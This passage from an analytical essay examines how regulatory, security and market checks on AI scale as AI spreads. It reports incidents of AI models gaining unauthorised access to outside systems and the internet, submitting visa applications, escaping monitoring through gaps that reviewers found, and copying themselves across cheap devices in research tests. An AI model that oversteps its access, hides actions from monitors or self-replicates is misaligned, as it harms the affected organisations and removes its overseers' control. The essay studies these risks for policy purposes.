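Other developers reacted faster than governments did. Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It published the result in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the July attack. OpenAI's training pause, described in Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), came 12 weeks after its own team first saw the warning signs.

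The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, may not have been responding to the attack. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a New York Post report that the inquiry had been under way for months when the agency confirmed it. The later steps look more like responses to the incidents. In October the agency demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported the demand for testimony twelve days later. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in mid-October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported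 the European Commission's questions in late November.

A second incident brought a much quicker response. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI apparently stopped training its most capable models within a day or so. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments and to fix the flaws they found, then resumed training on 1 October. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

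Neither pause applied to the models that customers were already using or to OpenAI's competitors. This matters because a penalty's effect depends on who bears it. If a penalty falls only on the company that causes an incident, then doubling the number of AI systems doubles both the incidents and the total penalty, and the burden per system stays the same. If every incident instead stopped every AI system for 11 days, one incident a year would stop each system for 3% of the year, and ten would stop it for 30%. A shared penalty like this would burden each system more as AI spreads, if incidents become more frequent as systems multiply.

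An industry-wide slowdown would work somewhat like that. According to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, but President Trump continued to support rapid development. Developers would also have to keep accepting the penalty, even though they would lose more by doing so the more often it applied.

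### Attackers follow the common program

Software has had something like a specialist enemy for decades. Geer, Bace and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk, because a single worm could strike most of the world's computers at once. Uniform rice fields are vulnerable to blast disease for a similar reason.

Developing an attack costs about the same however many computers it reaches, so a popular program is a more profitable target. Suppose one program has 900,000 users and another has 100,000, and an attack on either costs $150,000 to develop and earns $1 per user. Attackers would make $750,000 from the popular program and lose money on the other, so they leave its users alone. As the popular program gains users, any flaws that are more expensive to exploit also become worth exploiting. The danger to each user therefore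 rises as the program spreads, the same pattern that protects rare trees.

Popular products also earn their makers money to spend on defence. Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, told Scripps News in 2026 that phones and computers are relatively secure because Apple, Google and Microsoft employ engineers who design them carefully and fix new flaws. In the example, if such engineers protected nine-tenths of the popular program's users, an attack would earn only $90,000 and would no longer be worth developing.

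The recent attacks fit both effects. Scripps News reports in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) that a network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf infected more than two million machines, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes whose makers add no security features. The brands may be obscure, but the boxes typically run similar stripped-down versions of Android, and nobody defends them. Attackers seem to look for large numbers of weakly defended machines, and market share alone doesn't reliably show where those are.

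A component can also be common without being noticed. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that several popular web programs use, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Someone who chose between those programs for variety would have been exposed to the flaw whichever one they picked.

These attacks have been a weak check on the vendor. Windows is still the most common operating system on desktop computers, more than twenty years after Geer's warning. The vendor's customers bore much of the harm. The WannaCry attack disrupted Britain's National Health Service, the carmaker Renault and the German railways. Attacks on a widely used AI model would similarly harm the hospitals and companies that relied on it, so they would resemble the countermeasure in the toy model that burdens people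 as well as AI.

### When both sides spend more

If attackers and defenders both increase their efforts as AI spreads, the advantage may shift from one side to the other. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled land invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, increasing investment by both sides favoured the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

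A simplified version shows why this happens with software. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of them, independently of each other. Defenders repair whatever they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they have found and the defenders have missed, on average

20 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use if defenders make repairs | Flaws attackers can use if nobody can make repairs |
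|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 18 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 19.8 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort mostly helps the attackers. When both find nearly all of them, the defenders have already fixed almost everything the attackers discover. AI that searches for flaws cheaply could move both sides from the first situation toward the second, and the period in between would be the most dangerous.

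The last column applies to many cheap devices. Schneier pointed out that the owner of a home router usually cannot repair it and has to buy a new one. Repairs can also take a long time to reach users. Brotli's developers fixed the cause of the flaw in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but did not release a new version then. OpenAI announced the flaw in October.

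Better defence also depends on whether defenders have the tools. Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model against the July intrusion, and its co-founder Thomas Wolf argued that defenders need access to nearly the best models within hours or even minutes. A rule that slowed the spread of AI in general could therefore slow defenders too.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI models from different companies often fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines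 AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Shared weaknesses make it easier to build a countermeasure that works against AI systems in general, since a test that catches one model may catch the others. They also make a group of AI monitors less reliable. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they miss different ones at random, only 0.1% get past all three. If they all miss the same ones, 10% do.

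A countermeasure that runs on AI could expand as the number of records to check grows. In September, Anthropic described an automatic scan of roughly 481 million records of its models' activity, which picked out 9.2 million for its Claude model to review, more than any team of people could read. The search found the three incidents from July again, plus a fourth that Anthropic had already discovered, and no others as severe. But Claude was reviewing the behaviour of Claude models, so it may share some of their faults.

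The same outside partner built the tests in which all four incidents occurred. Its mistake therefore exposed several organisations to several models, and no weakness in the models was the common cause.

In October, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form between May and August. The department processed none of them and found no damage to its systems, according to Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. In its September search, Anthropic may have rated these applications as less severe than the break-ins, or the search may not have covered the records.

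Outside reviewers also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a way agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

### Pressure to relax the check

Competition can weaken a countermeasure as AI spreads. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As more companies become able to build advanced AI, any one of them is less likely to have such a lead, so a promise with this condition is less likely to lead to a pause.

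The White House accord of 29 September was voluntary. When a reporter asked Trump whether it was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The accord has since become more specific. In December, the White House said the six signatories had committed to hiring outside auditors by the end of the month and to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also agreed to publish a timetable for technical controls that would stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quoted the statement, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also reported the auditor deadline.

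Other federal steps have sounded firm but been vague about enforcement. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy, told companies that they had to disclose and remedy security incidents, but it named no penalties. A week later the force's head, Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said that developers were responsible for what their products did and that the government should not hold back development. The force has 120 days from 4 October, until around the beginning of February 2027, to make its recommendations.

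Companies with a stake in AI also spend money on politics. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that investors and executives, among them OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting more than $100 million into political groups to oppose strict AI rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation, announced in February 2026 that it would spend up to $8 million on advertising, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Judging by these sums, the industry seems to have more to spend than its critics, but this is not evidence that lobbying grows with the use of AI. The industry is also divided over regulation, and some opponents accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of promoting it to protect themselves from smaller rivals.

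Public opposition is the response most likely to grow as AI spreads. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters linked to data centres, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). If AI raises electricity prices, every new data centre gives more households a reason to object. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, though one poll cannot show whether that share is rising.

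Some of this pressure has reached Congress. Hashim and colleagues describe three federal proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. One would require developers to get a licence before releasing such a model. All three were still proposals in early December.

### Could AI spread without an owner?

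Laws, fines and lawsuits put pressure on whoever builds or runs an AI system, so they would have little effect on a program that copied itself from one hijacked machine to another with nobody in charge. Such a program would also be the closest thing in computing to a species that spreads by itself.

Researchers have already tested parts of AI models' ability to copy themselves. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, covers obtaining resources, copying a model's files out of a protected system, installing the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. None of the five models tested posed a credible threat, but they succeeded at many of the steps and were improving rapidly. In May 2026 the research group Palisade recorded a success rate of 81% in its own test of self-copying, according to the website Live in the Future. The targets had a known weakness, the researchers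 had told the agents to copy themselves, and the machines were powerful enough to run the copies.

Anthropic published a more detailed study in October. Its researchers ran one AI model across 15 linked Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or roughly two to three pages of text an hour. In another test, a small model set up an AI server on eight of nine types of hardware, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

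The researchers then tested a whole cycle of copying on eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other model with publicly available files completed the cycle without GLM-5.2's help. But GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device rather than a copy of itself. The researchers had also left the devices without password protection.

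Models small enough to run on cheap devices therefore cannot yet manage the process. Anthropic estimated that small models could catch up by the end of 2026. In one of its tests, the success rate of copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Varun Chandrasekaran, an outside computer scientist, found the results unsurprising but cautioned that nobody had independently verified them, according to AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). He thought people using AI to improve their attacks were currently a bigger threat than AI acting by itself. Anthropic's researchers said their estimates of how fast and how far such a program could spread were rough, because they were based on one type of device and on Kimwolf alone.

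They expect it to spread slowly at first, with infections doubling over days. If the number doubled every three days, then under the toy model's delay equation a response would have to come within about a day and a half to prevent an overshoot, whereas OpenAI took five weeks to announce its first pause. Automatic defences could act sooner, but many of the devices most at risk cannot receive repairs. Anthropic recommends making devices harder to infect beforehand and preparing for a world where such programs "are here to stay", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026).
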